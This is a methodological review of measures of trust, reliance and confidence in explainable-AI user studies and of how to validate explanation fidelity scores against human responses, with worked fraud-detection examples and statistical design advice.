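The distinction between cognitive and affective trust comes from research on people who work together. In a 1995 study of how managers trust their colleagues, Daniel McAllister separated trust based on judging a colleague competent and reliable from trust based on mutual care and concern. Madsen and Gregor applied this distinction to computer systems in 2000, in a questionnaire with five parts and five statements in each.

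| Part | Sample item | Kind of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "The system performs reliably." | Cognitive |
| Technical competence | "The system uses appropriate methods to reach decisions." | Cognitive |
| Understandability | "It is easy to follow what the system does." | Cognitive |
| Faith | "When I am uncertain about a decision I believe the system rather than myself." | Affective |
| Personal attachment | "I feel a sense of attachment to using the system." | Affective |

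Hoffman and colleagues report very high internal consistency for this questionnaire (an alpha of 0.94, where 1 is the maximum), meaning that people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others. They also question the "faith" part, whose items seem to them to be about reliance and uncertainty. Their objection is reasonable, because an analyst who believes the system over herself when she is unsure may simply know that it has the better record on such cases. For a study of fidelity, the average of the first three parts is therefore the cleanest measure of cognitive trust. Attachment is still worth measuring as a comparison, because if a more faithful chart raised attachment as much as perceived competence, participants might just be reporting that they liked the tool.

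Jian's scale combines judgements of competence, such as "dependable" and "reliable", with items closer to feelings, such as "wary" and "suspicious", in a single total.

Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire (2018) measures more things separately. Its 19 items form six subscales, including one for reliability and competence ("The system works reliably") and one for understanding and predictability ("The system reacts unpredictably", which is scored in reverse). Another subscale covers a person's general tendency to trust automation, which a short session with explanations is unlikely to change. Researchers often use only some of the subscales. For example, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, used three of them with people who audited alerts about attacks on drones. Two studies that report "trust in automation"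 may therefore be based on quite different questions.

### Satisfaction with the explanation

Hoffman and colleagues also wrote the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system. Users rate eight statements from 1 to 5, including that the explanation "has sufficient detail" and that it "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the tool.

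The scale is widely used, but there is little evidence that it is valid. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each of nine draft items was essential, useful or unnecessary, and dropped one that many found confusing. On a scale from −1 to 1, average agreement that the items were valid ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 across groups of raters. Hoffman and colleagues cite a threshold of 0.50.

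Hoffman and colleagues then had eight students and junior researchers rate good explanations and deliberately bad ones, which were sparse and partly false. The good ones scored higher, 42.75 against 30.00, but the difference was only marginally significant. The published numbers are also inconsistent. Eight items with a maximum of 5 can't total more than 40, so the volunteers may have used a different version of the scale. The reported F of 0.455 would give a p-value of about 0.5, not "p < .08", which suggests a misplaced decimal point. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but the test suggests at most that people notice when an explanation is obviously poor. A user study of fidelity needs a measure that works when both explanations seem reasonable.

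Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, add that the scale was not meant for untrained people, who make up most samples. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a related concern from an earlier review that lay people's satisfaction may not reflect the quality of an explanation. The XEQ scale is an alternative that covers a person's whole experience with an explanation system. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) describes a more formal development process, in which experts judged the items and a pilot study tested, among other things, whether people gave similar answers on a second occasion.

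Small changes of wording can also change what a satisfaction score describes. The original items refer to "this explanation", so a researcher could in principle collect one score per chart. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) uses "the explanations of how the trained model works", which gives one score for the whole set, so a researcher can't match it with the fidelity of any single chart. Another item is about whether the explanation shows how accurate the tool is. An attribution for one payment contains no information about accuracy, so a low rating on that item would be correct and wouldn't indicate a flaw in the chart.

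### Perceived predictability

Schuff and colleagues built a questionnaire that measures how well users feel they can predict what a system will do, which is a narrower concept than trust. It has six items, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give" and "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior." Users rate each item on a seven-point scale, and the score is the average rating. The researchers cut the list from 60 candidate items with the help of experts, interviews and a trial with 200 people.

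In that trial, participants saw a fictional program that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The researchers varied the number of examples and the program's consistency, and the ratings changed with both. The items are meant to cover three aspects of predictability (having seen enough examples, the system's consistency, and the overall impression), but the three scores correlated at around 0.9, so a single average is enough for most purposes.

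Another 200 people then saw a program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program adds up a fixed score for each word, so an explanation that displays these scores is faithful by construction. After 20 examples, participants predicted the program's output for new sentences (forward simulation) and then filled in the questionnaire. Schuff and colleagues report that perceived predictability significantly predicted how many outputs people got right, but this holds only in a statistical model that also adjusts for trust and other variables. The plain correlation between perceived predictability and correct predictions was 0.05, close to zero. In the adjusted model, people with higher trust made fewer correct predictions.

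When the researchers added random noise to the program, participants predicted it less accurately but didn't rate it as less predictable. With 25 people at each of the two noise levels, the study could have missed a modest drop in the ratings. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people fell back on their own reading of each review, which made the program feel familiar. An analyst who knows fraud well could overestimate the predictability of a fraud model in the same way.

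### Counting what operators do

To measure reliance, researchers usually have the operator decide alone, see the AI's advice and then make a final decision. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the two basic counts:

agreement = (final decisions that match the advice) / (all decisions)

switching = (decisions changed to match the advice) / (decisions that first differed from it)

Neither count takes account of whether the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that do, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out in full:

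RAIR = (wrong first decisions corrected after right advice) / (wrong first decisions followed by right advice)

RSR = (right first decisions kept after wrong advice) / (right first decisions followed by wrong advice)

RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Suppose three analysts each review 40 payments, and the model is right on 30 of them. On those 30, each analyst's first decision is right for 20 and wrong for 10. On the 10 where the model is wrong, each analyst's first decision is right for 7 and wrong for 3, which makes 27 right first decisions in total. Each analyst therefore disagrees with the model at first on 17 payments, and each switches to the model's answer on 9 of those.

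| | Analyst A | Analyst B | Analyst C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (of 10) | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Switches to wrong advice (of 7) | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Switching | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| RAIR | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Final accuracy | 75% | 90% | 55% |

Agreement and switching are identical for all three, although B uses the advice very well and C would do better without it. A ends up exactly as accurate as the model alone. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) notes that under Schemmer's framework, reliance is appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. Only B meets this standard.

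An older, simpler measure counts every final acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. For A this gives 6 of 10. But on three of those six payments she had reached the same wrong answer before she saw the advice, so the model can't have misled her. RAIR and RSR require a first decision so that such cases can be excluded, but this leaves few cases to measure. Nguyen and colleagues gave their participants 20 alerts, of which the system got six wrong, so each person's RSR could depend on six decisions at most. If a participant gets none of those six right at first, RSR is undefined.

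Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) should be kept separate, because an explanation can change one without changing the other. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR.

### Physiological signals

Sensors can record an operator's state without interrupting the work. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research linking sensor signals to mental and emotional states. Electrical activity in the brain (EEG) correlates with mental load and attention. Heart activity and skin conductance indicate arousal and stress. Gaze, facial expression and voice reflect engagement and emotion.

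Fernando and colleagues propose to estimate trust from these signals, partly because studies have found lower trust under stress and heavy workload. Their framework is conceptual, and they don't test whether the estimates would be right. The main difficulty is identifying the cause of the stress. An analyst's pulse may rise because the chart is confusing, the payment is large, or the queue is long. Such signals could help show that one chart takes more effort to read than another, but they are a poor replacement for asking an analyst how sure she is.

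### Why the measures come apart

Suppose the model flags a payment, and the chart shows that the hour of the transaction contributed most to the flag. The analyst knows this customer works nights, so she overrides the flag with more confidence than she would have had without the chart, and she trusts the model a little less. The explanation was useful, but a researcher who expected confidence and trust to rise together would count it as a failure. On another payment, the chart might show a detail she had missed, and she would then trust the model more and her own judgement less.

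Stated trust is also only loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants' questionnaire answers about relying on the system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which leaves about 82% of the variation in following the advice unexplained. The correlation with how often they used the explanations was only 0.26, and people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the system less. Nguyen and colleagues found that behaviour differed between two interfaces that participants trusted almost equally, with an RSR of 0.29 for one and 0.11 for the other.

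Self-report measures can also give conflicting results. In the restaurant-review study, heat maps led to higher perceived predictability but lower trust than bar charts of the same word scores. Baer and colleagues found that self-reported understanding tracked actual understanding only when the explanations were correct.

A researcher also cannot tell from a trust score alone whether the trust is deserved. An average of 5.5 out of 7 might be too low for a model that is right 99% of the time and far too high for one that is right 60% of the time, and no formula converts points on the scale into accuracy. One solution is to compare systems of different quality. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, had participants rate two image classifiers. The first scored 99% on one set of images and 80% on another, while the second scored 95% and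 90%. The researchers considered the second more trustworthy, because the first might have memorised its data, and checked whether participants trusted it more. This tests whether people place more trust in the more trustworthy system, but not whether they trust either system the right amount. To test that, a researcher can ask participants on each case how likely the AI is to be right, and draw a calibration curve from their answers.

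### When to ask, and what asking changes

Operators should rate their confidence immediately after making a decision and before learning the outcome. Once an analyst knows that a payment was fraudulent, she can hardly report accurately how sure she was when she made the decision.

Hoffman and colleagues say that the items on their trust questionnaire suit a period of use rather than the moment after a first explanation, because a newcomer has no basis for judging whether a tool is reliable. But the longer the period, the more factors besides the explanations will have affected the answers. Silva and colleagues asked 286 people to answer multiple-choice questions with a virtual assistant's help. Participants rated their understanding and agreement in every scenario, but filled in Jian's trust scale only at the end. By then, they had seen the correct answer to each question and a running total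 of their score. Their final trust could therefore reflect how often the assistant had been right as much as how good its explanations were.

The questions can also change the behaviour that the researcher wants to observe. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made a first decision before they saw the advice. RAIR and RSR cannot be computed without that first decision, but asking for it probably has some of the same effect as "cognitive forcing", which Raees and Papangelis list among the interventions that improved reliance. Cognitive forcing means making people stop and think before they accept advice. In a real fraud department, the risk score is on the screen from the start, so analysts may follow wrong advice more often than an experiment suggests.

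A confidence question after every payment may have a similar but milder effect, because an analyst who has to say how sure she is may look at the payment again. A researcher can check for this by leaving the question out for a randomly chosen group and comparing that group's decisions and decision times with everyone else's.

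## What a correlation with confidence could validate

Suppose a researcher computes a fidelity score for 200 fraud charts, records how confident analysts are after seeing each one, and finds a correlation of 0.2. She might take this as support for any of three claims:

- The score measures fidelity.
- Fidelity matters to operators.
- The score can stand in for a user study, because it predicts how operators will respond to a new explanation.

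If the score is related to confidence only through fidelity, and the relationships are linear, the correlation is a product:

correlation of score with confidence = (correlation of score with fidelity) × (correlation of fidelity with confidence)

A correlation of 0.2 could come from a good measure of something analysts barely respond to (0.8 × 0.25) or from a poor measure of something that affects them strongly (0.25 × 0.8). A result near zero is just as ambiguous. To find out which factor is weak, the researcher needs separate evidence on one of them. For example, she could test the score on models whose workings she knows, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did with decision trees.

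The score can also predict confidence for reasons unrelated to fidelity. If sharp heat maps get better deletion scores and also look more convincing, the score will correlate with confidence even if users are indifferent to fidelity. This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants a substitute for a user study. That developer could even use the number of bars in the chart, provided it kept predicting confidence for new explainers and new users.

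### The operator's limited view

There is a general objection to checking fidelity scores against confidence, which comes largely from Jacovi and Goldberg's reasoning about plausibility:

1. Fidelity is a relation between the explanation and the model.
2. The operator cannot see the model.
3. The operator's confidence therefore responds to plausibility.
4. Confidence therefore cannot certify fidelity.

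*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) describes a thought experiment in which an explanation convinces the user and accurately reflects how system A reached its answer. Someone then replaces A with system B, which works differently, but leaves the explanation unchanged. The explanation is as convincing as before but no longer faithful to how the system works. If the user sees the same screen in both cases, confidence ratings cannot reveal the difference.

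Operators may still help determine what counts as fidelity. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* describes fidelity as a relation only partly specified by its general definition, and bases the choice of a specific measure on explanatory, institutional and normative considerations. How operators read a chart is relevant to that choice. But a researcher can learn this by asking them or watching them work, and measuring their confidence adds little information.

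Operators can get indirect evidence about a model they can't see. An analyst with a test version of the model can check a counterfactual explanation by running the altered payment. People can also use an explanation to predict an output they haven't seen, a task called forward simulation. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that an explanation derived only from the model can improve such predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude people's opinions of an explanation from fidelity testing, but they list forward simulation among the existing tests of fidelity. Its evidence is the participant's predictions, not their opinion. The method is imperfect because people may predict from their own knowledge of the task, as they seem to have done in the restaurant-review study.

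### Learning over many cases

An operator who works with a model for months can also test its explanations informally. Suppose a payment scores 0.82 and the chart attributes 0.40 of that to the late hour. If that attribution is right and the features act separately, an otherwise identical payment at an ordinary hour should score about 0.42. If the operator keeps seeing such payments score around 0.80, she has good reason to doubt the charts.

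Learning this way is difficult for several reasons. Near-identical payments are rare when the data has 54 features, and since the chart shows only four, two payments that look alike may differ in a feature the operator can't see. She also learns mainly about the explainer as a whole. If one chart in ten is wrong and nothing on the screen distinguishes it, experience may lower her general trust in the charts, but it can't make her less confident specifically on the payments whose charts are wrong.

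The usual feedback in a fraud department, such as the bank's confirmation that a payment was fraudulent, shows the analyst whether the model's output was right, but not whether the chart was. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) use "extrinsic" for trust that comes from a record of good behaviour. Intrinsic trust, by contrast, requires the user to understand the model's actual reasoning and find that it matches their idea of good reasoning. A good record would build extrinsic trust even if the charts were random.

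Long experience therefore weakens the objection when it is applied to trust in the explainer as a whole, but much less when it is applied to confidence ratings on single charts, especially in an hour-long study.

### Whether confidence follows plausibility

The objection assumes that operators respond to plausibility because they lack information about fidelity. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) gave 22 computer science students and 22 doctors that information by showing them a series of heat maps, each with a fidelity score. The score was either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95), and the map highlighted either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant part. Participants rated the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The models were fictional, and the researchers drew the maps and assigned the scores themselves.

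On chest X-rays, doctors rated the model 1.11 points higher when a low-fidelity map highlighted the relevant region, compared with 1.81 points higher for high-fidelity maps. A map with a fidelity of 0.05 is poor evidence about the model, so it should hardly matter which part of the image it highlights. The doctors may have discounted the low-fidelity maps, but only by about two-fifths, and Han and colleagues report no test of that discount.

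Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople, in contrast, base their trust on fidelity, but the evidence for this is weak. A high fidelity score raised the students' ratings of the X-ray models by 0.32 points when the map highlighted the relevant region and by 0.09 when it didn't, and neither difference was significant. Trust also probably shouldn't always rise with fidelity. If a faithful map highlights the background of an X-ray, the model probably has a serious flaw, and the high score is a reason to take that flaw seriously.

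Chen and colleagues also found that people were more likely to agree with a model when its explanation fitted their intuitions. Neither study measured confidence in a decision, but both suggest that plausibility strongly affects operators who know the subject. Han's results suggest that displaying a fidelity score only partly corrects this.

Even so, plausibility can be evidence of fidelity. If a model uses sensible evidence, a faithful explanation will usually look sensible and a random one won't, so confidence will rise with fidelity. If the model relies on a printed label in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful map will look absurd and an unfaithful one may look better. A researcher who validated a score against confidence on the first model would be wrong to rely on that validation for the second, where a faithful explanation is most needed. The objection is therefore right that confidence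 can't establish fidelity, although the two may correlate in some sets of cases.

### When trust should fall

The main reply to the objection is that higher confidence is the wrong criterion, and that researchers should look at calibrated trust or task performance instead. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) distinguishes warranted from unwarranted trust and distrust, and recommends avoiding the unwarranted form of each. By this standard, a faithful explanation of a wrong output should lower trust if it exposes the error.

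Suppose analysts rate their trust in each output from 0 to 100. With low-fidelity charts, they give an average of 60 whether the AI is right or wrong. High-fidelity charts raise this to 80 where the AI is right and lower it to 40 where it is wrong. If p is the share of cases where the AI is right, the difference across all cases is

pooled difference = 20p − 20(1 − p) = 40p − 20

| AI is right in | Average trust, low fidelity | Average trust, high fidelity | Pooled difference |
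|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of cases | 60 | 52 | −8 |
| 50% of cases | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 70% of cases | 60 | 68 | +8 |
| 90% of cases | 60 | 76 | +16 |

The charts and the analysts' reactions to them are the same in every row. With high-fidelity charts, analysts trust right outputs 40 points more than wrong ones, and with low-fidelity charts they trust both equally. Yet a researcher who pooled the cases would call the fidelity score useless at 50% accuracy and useful at 90%.

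Researchers often choose the mix of cases in a study. Nguyen and colleagues' 20 alerts included six that the system got wrong, and with that mix the pooled difference here would be +8. At a bank whose model was right 95% of the time, it would be +18. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports a real case in which the effect of fidelity on trust differed with the classifier's accuracy, though not in this neat pattern.

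A positive pooled difference can also be misleading. If a more attractive chart raised trust from 60 to 76 on every payment, the pooled difference at 90% accuracy would be +16 too, but the chart wouldn't help anyone find the errors. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a well-funded developer builds both a good model and a polished interface. Users who trust the model because of the interface happen to be right, but their trust is unwarranted because it wouldn't fall if the model got worse. To test for this, they suggest measuring trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

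They add that a user who risks nothing can't trust or distrust the AI. A participant who already knows the answer to a trivial question doesn't depend on the AI, so asking whether they trust it measures little.

The expected sign of the correlation also differs for decision confidence. When a faithful chart reveals a bad reason for a flag, as with the customer who works nights, the analyst should trust the flag less and feel more confident in overriding it. A researcher should therefore compare trust with whether the AI was right, and decision confidence with whether the analyst was right.

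### What the operator has to know

A faithful explanation doesn't necessarily expose errors. Chen and colleagues prove that once a person can see the model's output, an explanation derived only from the model can't help them tell whether the output is wrong, unless they know something about the task. Their example is an alien who understands no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string with sports but, unlike a person who reads English, can't judge whether the association makes sense. The proof concerns single cases and assumes that the person's knowledge stays fixed, so it doesn't cover someone who learns from feedback.

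Wrong knowledge can make a faithful explanation harmful. Chen and colleagues describe a model that detects fake hotel reviews and treats the word "Chicago" as important. The word is useful because the fake reviews in that dataset were about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a review tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. A reader who didn't know this might think the model was mistaken, and the faithful explanation would then make her distrust a correct output. If she worked out the reason, the same explanation would teach her something about fake reviews.

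Some wrong outputs also have sensible explanations. If a thief buys the same things as the cardholder, a faithful chart will show ordinary reasons for passing the payment. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found a related problem when the model had low confidence. The explanations showed sensible reasons that would often appear however confident the model was, so they offered little warning. The paper suggests that explanations meant to calibrate trust in single predictions should vary with each prediction's uncertainty.

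A calibration study can therefore give a null result even when the fidelity score is right, because the participants may not have known enough to use a faithful explanation, or the errors may not have been visible in the features. A positive result doesn't prove fidelity, since Jacovi and Goldberg's rigged highlights would produce one too. Calibrated trust is the better test of whether explanations help operators, but researchers still have to establish fidelity by other means.

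### Stability is partly visible

Operators' limited view of the model is less of a problem when they judge stability. If two nearly identical payments get the same risk score but very different charts, an analyst can see the inconsistency without knowing anything about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg consider such comparisons better at disproving fidelity than at proving it. One clear counterexample can cast doubt on an explainer, but proving fidelity would require checking a very large number of inputs.

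However, the analyst has to see both payments. Researchers usually compute stability from slightly altered copies of a case, which operators never see. If each analyst sees every payment once, a chart's instability can't directly affect her confidence in a decision. Stability and confidence could still correlate because both are related to something else. For example, explanations may be less stable where the model is close to switching between "risk" and "no risk", and analysts may also find those payments hardest. Stability itself is more likely to affect trust ratings given after a session that includes similar cases.

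High stability isn't necessarily good either. A chart that never changes carries no information, but if analysts found it reassuring, a correlation between stability and trust would count in its favour.

Rosenfeld proposes to measure stability by making small changes to the data and checking how similar the resulting explanations are. He then subtracts a penalty from the system's performance:

penalty = λ × (1 − similarity)

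where λ is a weight that the researcher chooses and a similarity of 1 means identical explanations. A constant explanation has no penalty. Rosenfeld therefore also describes a test in which the researcher randomly shuffles the labels in the training data. An explanation that stays the same after this doesn't depend on what the model learned, and he considers it worthless. For a fraud chart, a simpler check is whether it changes between payments that the model scores differently for different reasons.

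### Human judgement as a criterion

Schuff and colleagues want researchers to validate computed scores against people. They studied systems that answer questions from Wikipedia articles and select the sentences that support each answer. Seventy-five crowdworkers rated ten real systems and five artificial ones. Most correlations between the computed scores and the ratings were below 0.5. Seven of the real systems got higher usability ratings than the reference answers and sentences, which the dataset's creators treat as perfect. Only five people rated each system, so the exact ranking of the systems is uncertain.

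The score that determined the systems' official ranking also became less closely related to the ratings over about three years, and some correlations turned negative. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Chance could also have contributed, because there were only ten real systems spread over that period. Schuff and colleagues recommend rechecking scores periodically and separately for each group of users, since a score that works for high-school students may not work for researchers. Both checks would help anyone who wants a score to replace a user study.

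It seems to conflict with Jacovi and Goldberg, who argue that a test of fidelity should not involve human judgement of explanation quality. They also reject reference explanations written by people, because a method must also be able to explain wrong outputs. If a model classifies a wolf as a dog because of the background, an expert's reference would highlight the animal, and a faithful explanation would score lower because it highlights the background.

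The two positions are mostly about different properties. Schuff and colleagues say they take fidelity for granted and discuss only qualities that people can perceive without access to the model. Most of the scores in their experiment compare a system's output with human annotations, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's reasoning they don't measure fidelity anyway. The disagreement is over scores such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Schuff and colleagues criticise earlier work for not showing how these relate to what users perceive. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies that users' perceptions can't settle whether such scores measure fidelity. Both can be right, because evidence about users' perceptions would show whether the scores are useful to people without showing whether they measure fidelity.

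Rosenfeld wants user studies built around objective scores. He worries about confirmation bias, in which researchers design a study that favours their own explanation and then treat satisfied users as proof that it works. If the explanation has low fidelity, it is unclear what the users were satisfied with. He proposes four scores: the performance gap between the black box and a transparent model, the number of rules in the explanation, the number of features it uses, and its stability. Researchers could then use user studies to find out, for example, how large a performance gap people should accept in return for transparency.

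Measuring fidelity before running a user study is sensible, but Rosenfeld goes too far when he says that confirmation bias can't affect his scores. Researchers still choose the penalty weights and how many rules or features to allow without a penalty. His preference for fewer rules and features is also partly an assumption about what people understand, which only a study with people can test. When he questions the assumption that better explanations help people, his evidence comes from a user study with 3,800 participants, in which more detailed explanations hurt performance.

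Dembinsky and colleagues propose using computed scores to measure fidelity and, separately, human studies as the gold standard for whether explanations help people. On this view, researchers can still use a fidelity score to check explanations even if they drop it as a predictor of confidence. A US lender's refusal notice has to give the real reasons for the decision, whether or not the applicant could tell them from invented ones. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The worst explanation may be one that convinces the judge but doesn't reflect the model, and it could score highly in a study of the judge's confidence.

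## How to design and analyse a correlation study

### What each data point stands for

To calculate a correlation, a researcher pairs each computed score with a human response. Each pair can describe an explanation method, a single explanation, a decision or a participant.

| Data point | Computed score | Human response |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation method | Average over all its charts | Average over everyone who saw them |
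| Single explanation | Score of that chart | Average rating of that chart |
| Single decision | Score of the chart on the screen | One analyst's rating |
| Participant | Average score of the charts she saw | Her trust rating after the session |

The choice can change the answer completely. Suppose three explainers each produce charts for the same three payments. Each cell below gives a chart's fidelity score (higher is better) and the analysts' average confidence.

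| | Payment 1 | Payment 2 | Payment 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 0.2, 70% | 0.3, 75% | 0.4, 80% | 0.3, 75% |
| Explainer B | 0.4, 60% | 0.5, 65% | 0.6, 70% | 0.5, 65% |
| Explainer C | 0.6, 50% | 0.7, 55% | 0.8, 60% | 0.7, 55% |

The correlation between fidelity and confidence is −1 across the three explainers' averages, +1 across the payments of any one explainer, and −0.6 across all nine charts. The −1 could arise if explainer C drew accurate but crowded charts, and the +1 if payment 3 were an easy case that every explainer described well and every analyst felt sure about. Neither of these two correlations would then show that fidelity affects confidence.

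A correlation between people can reverse within each person. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, give speed and accuracy as an example. People who work faster than others also tend to be more accurate, but anyone who speeds up makes more mistakes. Averaging each person's data can also hide a strong correlation. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, constructed data for ten people in which two measures correlated at 0.96 within individuals. After they averaged each person's data, the correlation was 0.13.

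Researchers who evaluate machine-written text face the same choice of what each data point should represent. BLEU scores a machine translation by comparing it with a reference translation. According to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019), BLEU correlates with human judgement at above 0.9 when each data point is a system translating into English, but below 0.5 when each is a single segment of text. A developer could therefore use BLEU to choose a system, but not to find that system's bad sentences. Similarly, a bank needs a correlation across methods to choose an explainer, and one across individual charts to decide which doubtful charts to hide.

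A good design has several explainers explain the same payments. The researcher can then compare the explainers' averages, or calculate a correlation for each payment and average the results. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives formulas for both. The per-payment correlations are useful because the difficulty of the payment can't affect them.

### Three correlation coefficients

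Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² ]

Here x is the score, y is the response, and the bars stand for averages. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so only the order of the values matters. It suits scores such as infidelity, which have no upper limit. Suppose five charts have infidelities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, and analysts' average confidence in their decisions is 80%, 75%, 70%, 65% and 60%. Spearman's correlation is −1 because confidence falls every time infidelity rises. Pearson's is only −0.72 because the infidelity of 100 keeps the five points from lying close to a straight line.

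Kendall's tau is the share of chart pairs that the score and the rating put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is usually closer to zero than Pearson's correlation for the same data. If scores and ratings are normally distributed, a tau of 0.5 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.71. Schuff and colleagues found that most correlations in their study of question-answering systems were below 0.5, but they used tau, so this result is less discouraging than it may seem.

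### A model for repeated decisions

When each analyst rates many charts, ratings from the same analyst are not independent. The fraud study collected 3,735 reviews from 37 people, and someone who tends to answer "strong" will do so throughout. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) describes the same problem with 150 ratings per participant and recommends mixed-effects models, which estimate each participant's tendency along with the effects of interest.

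Confidence ratings are also ordinal: "strong" is above "moderate", but nobody knows by how much. An ordinal model assumes that a continuous level of confidence lies behind the answers, and estimates the cutpoints at which people move from one label to the next. For a study of fidelity, the model could be

log odds of level k or higher = β₁ × score + β₂ × difficulty + β₃ × model error + β₄ × expertise + participant + payment + chart − θₖ

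where θₖ is the cutpoint below level k. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues fitted an ordinal mixed-effects model with similar controls. The participant term allows for people who give high ratings in general. The chart term matters because everyone who rates a chart sees the same score. Without it, the model would treat 20 ratings of one chart as 20 separate tests of whether the score predicts confidence. A fuller version also lets the effect of the score differ between participants, as *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) did for the effect of different language models on ratings.

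The best measure of difficulty is the confidence of a separate group who review the same payments without charts. Even then, some differences between payments will remain, and the payment term doesn't fully remove them if they are related to the score. A researcher can solve this by replacing each chart's score with two numbers, the average score of all the charts for that payment and the chart's difference from that average. The coefficient of the difference then comes only from comparing charts of the same payment.

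Three levels may be too few for a rating scale. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) found ordinal models unstable for three-level ratings when many answers were at the top or bottom of the scale, and treated the ratings as ordinary numbers instead. Using five or six levels reduces the risk of this instability.

### Reading an odds ratio

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Raising e to the power of the model's coefficient β₁ gives an odds ratio, so a coefficient of 0.405 gives an odds ratio of 1.5. If the score is standardised, a rise of one standard deviation then multiplies the odds of a higher rating by 1.5.

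An odds ratio of 1.5 multiplies the odds of a "strong" answer by 1.5, not the probability. For an analyst who answers "strong" on 40% of payments, the odds rise from 0.67 (40/60) to 1, which is a probability of 50%. For one who answers "strong" on 90%, the odds rise from 9 to 13.5, but the probability rises only to 93%. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio below 1 means lower confidence. In the fraud study, the ratio for the model's uncertainty was 0.44, so greater uncertainty cut the odds of a higher confidence rating by more than half.

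The model assumes the same ratio at every cutpoint. If better charts turned many "weak" answers into "moderate" ones but never produced a "strong" one, a single ratio would hide this.

A researcher can add an interaction between explanation quality and correctness to test whether the effect of quality depends on being right. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) uses the correctness of the participant's judgement, and interprets a positive interaction as confidence rising even when people are wrong. But the meaning of the sign depends on how the researcher codes correctness, so it is safer to report the effect separately for right and wrong cases. It is also cleaner to group cases by whether the AI was right than by whether the participant was, because an explanatory chart can change the participant's judgement but not the AI's output.

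### How many explanations a study needs

Fisher's transformation converts a correlation into a number whose sampling error is approximately normal:

z = ½ ln[ (1 + r) / (1 − r) ], with standard error 1/√(n − 3)

For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the correlation if it exists, the number of explanations needed is

n = 3 + [ (1.96 + 0.84) / z ]²

| True correlation | Explanations needed |
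|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 29 |
| 0.3 | about 85 |
| 0.2 | about 194 |
| 0.1 | about 783 |

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) used 25 or 30 explanations per dataset. They justified these sample sizes using Fisher's transformation, and say they give 80% power to detect correlations of 0.5 or more. With 25 explanations, the power to detect a correlation of 0.5 is closer to 73%.

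A comparison of explanation methods is usually much weaker. With eight methods, a correlation is significant only if it exceeds about 0.71. If the true correlation were 0.5, fewer than one study in four would find a significant result, and all of those would overestimate the correlation. If the observed correlation were 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.32 to 0.89. Recruiting more participants makes each method's average more precise, but the correlation is still calculated from only eight data points.

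### Unreliable measures

Random error in either measure weakens the observed correlation. This is called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of rating)

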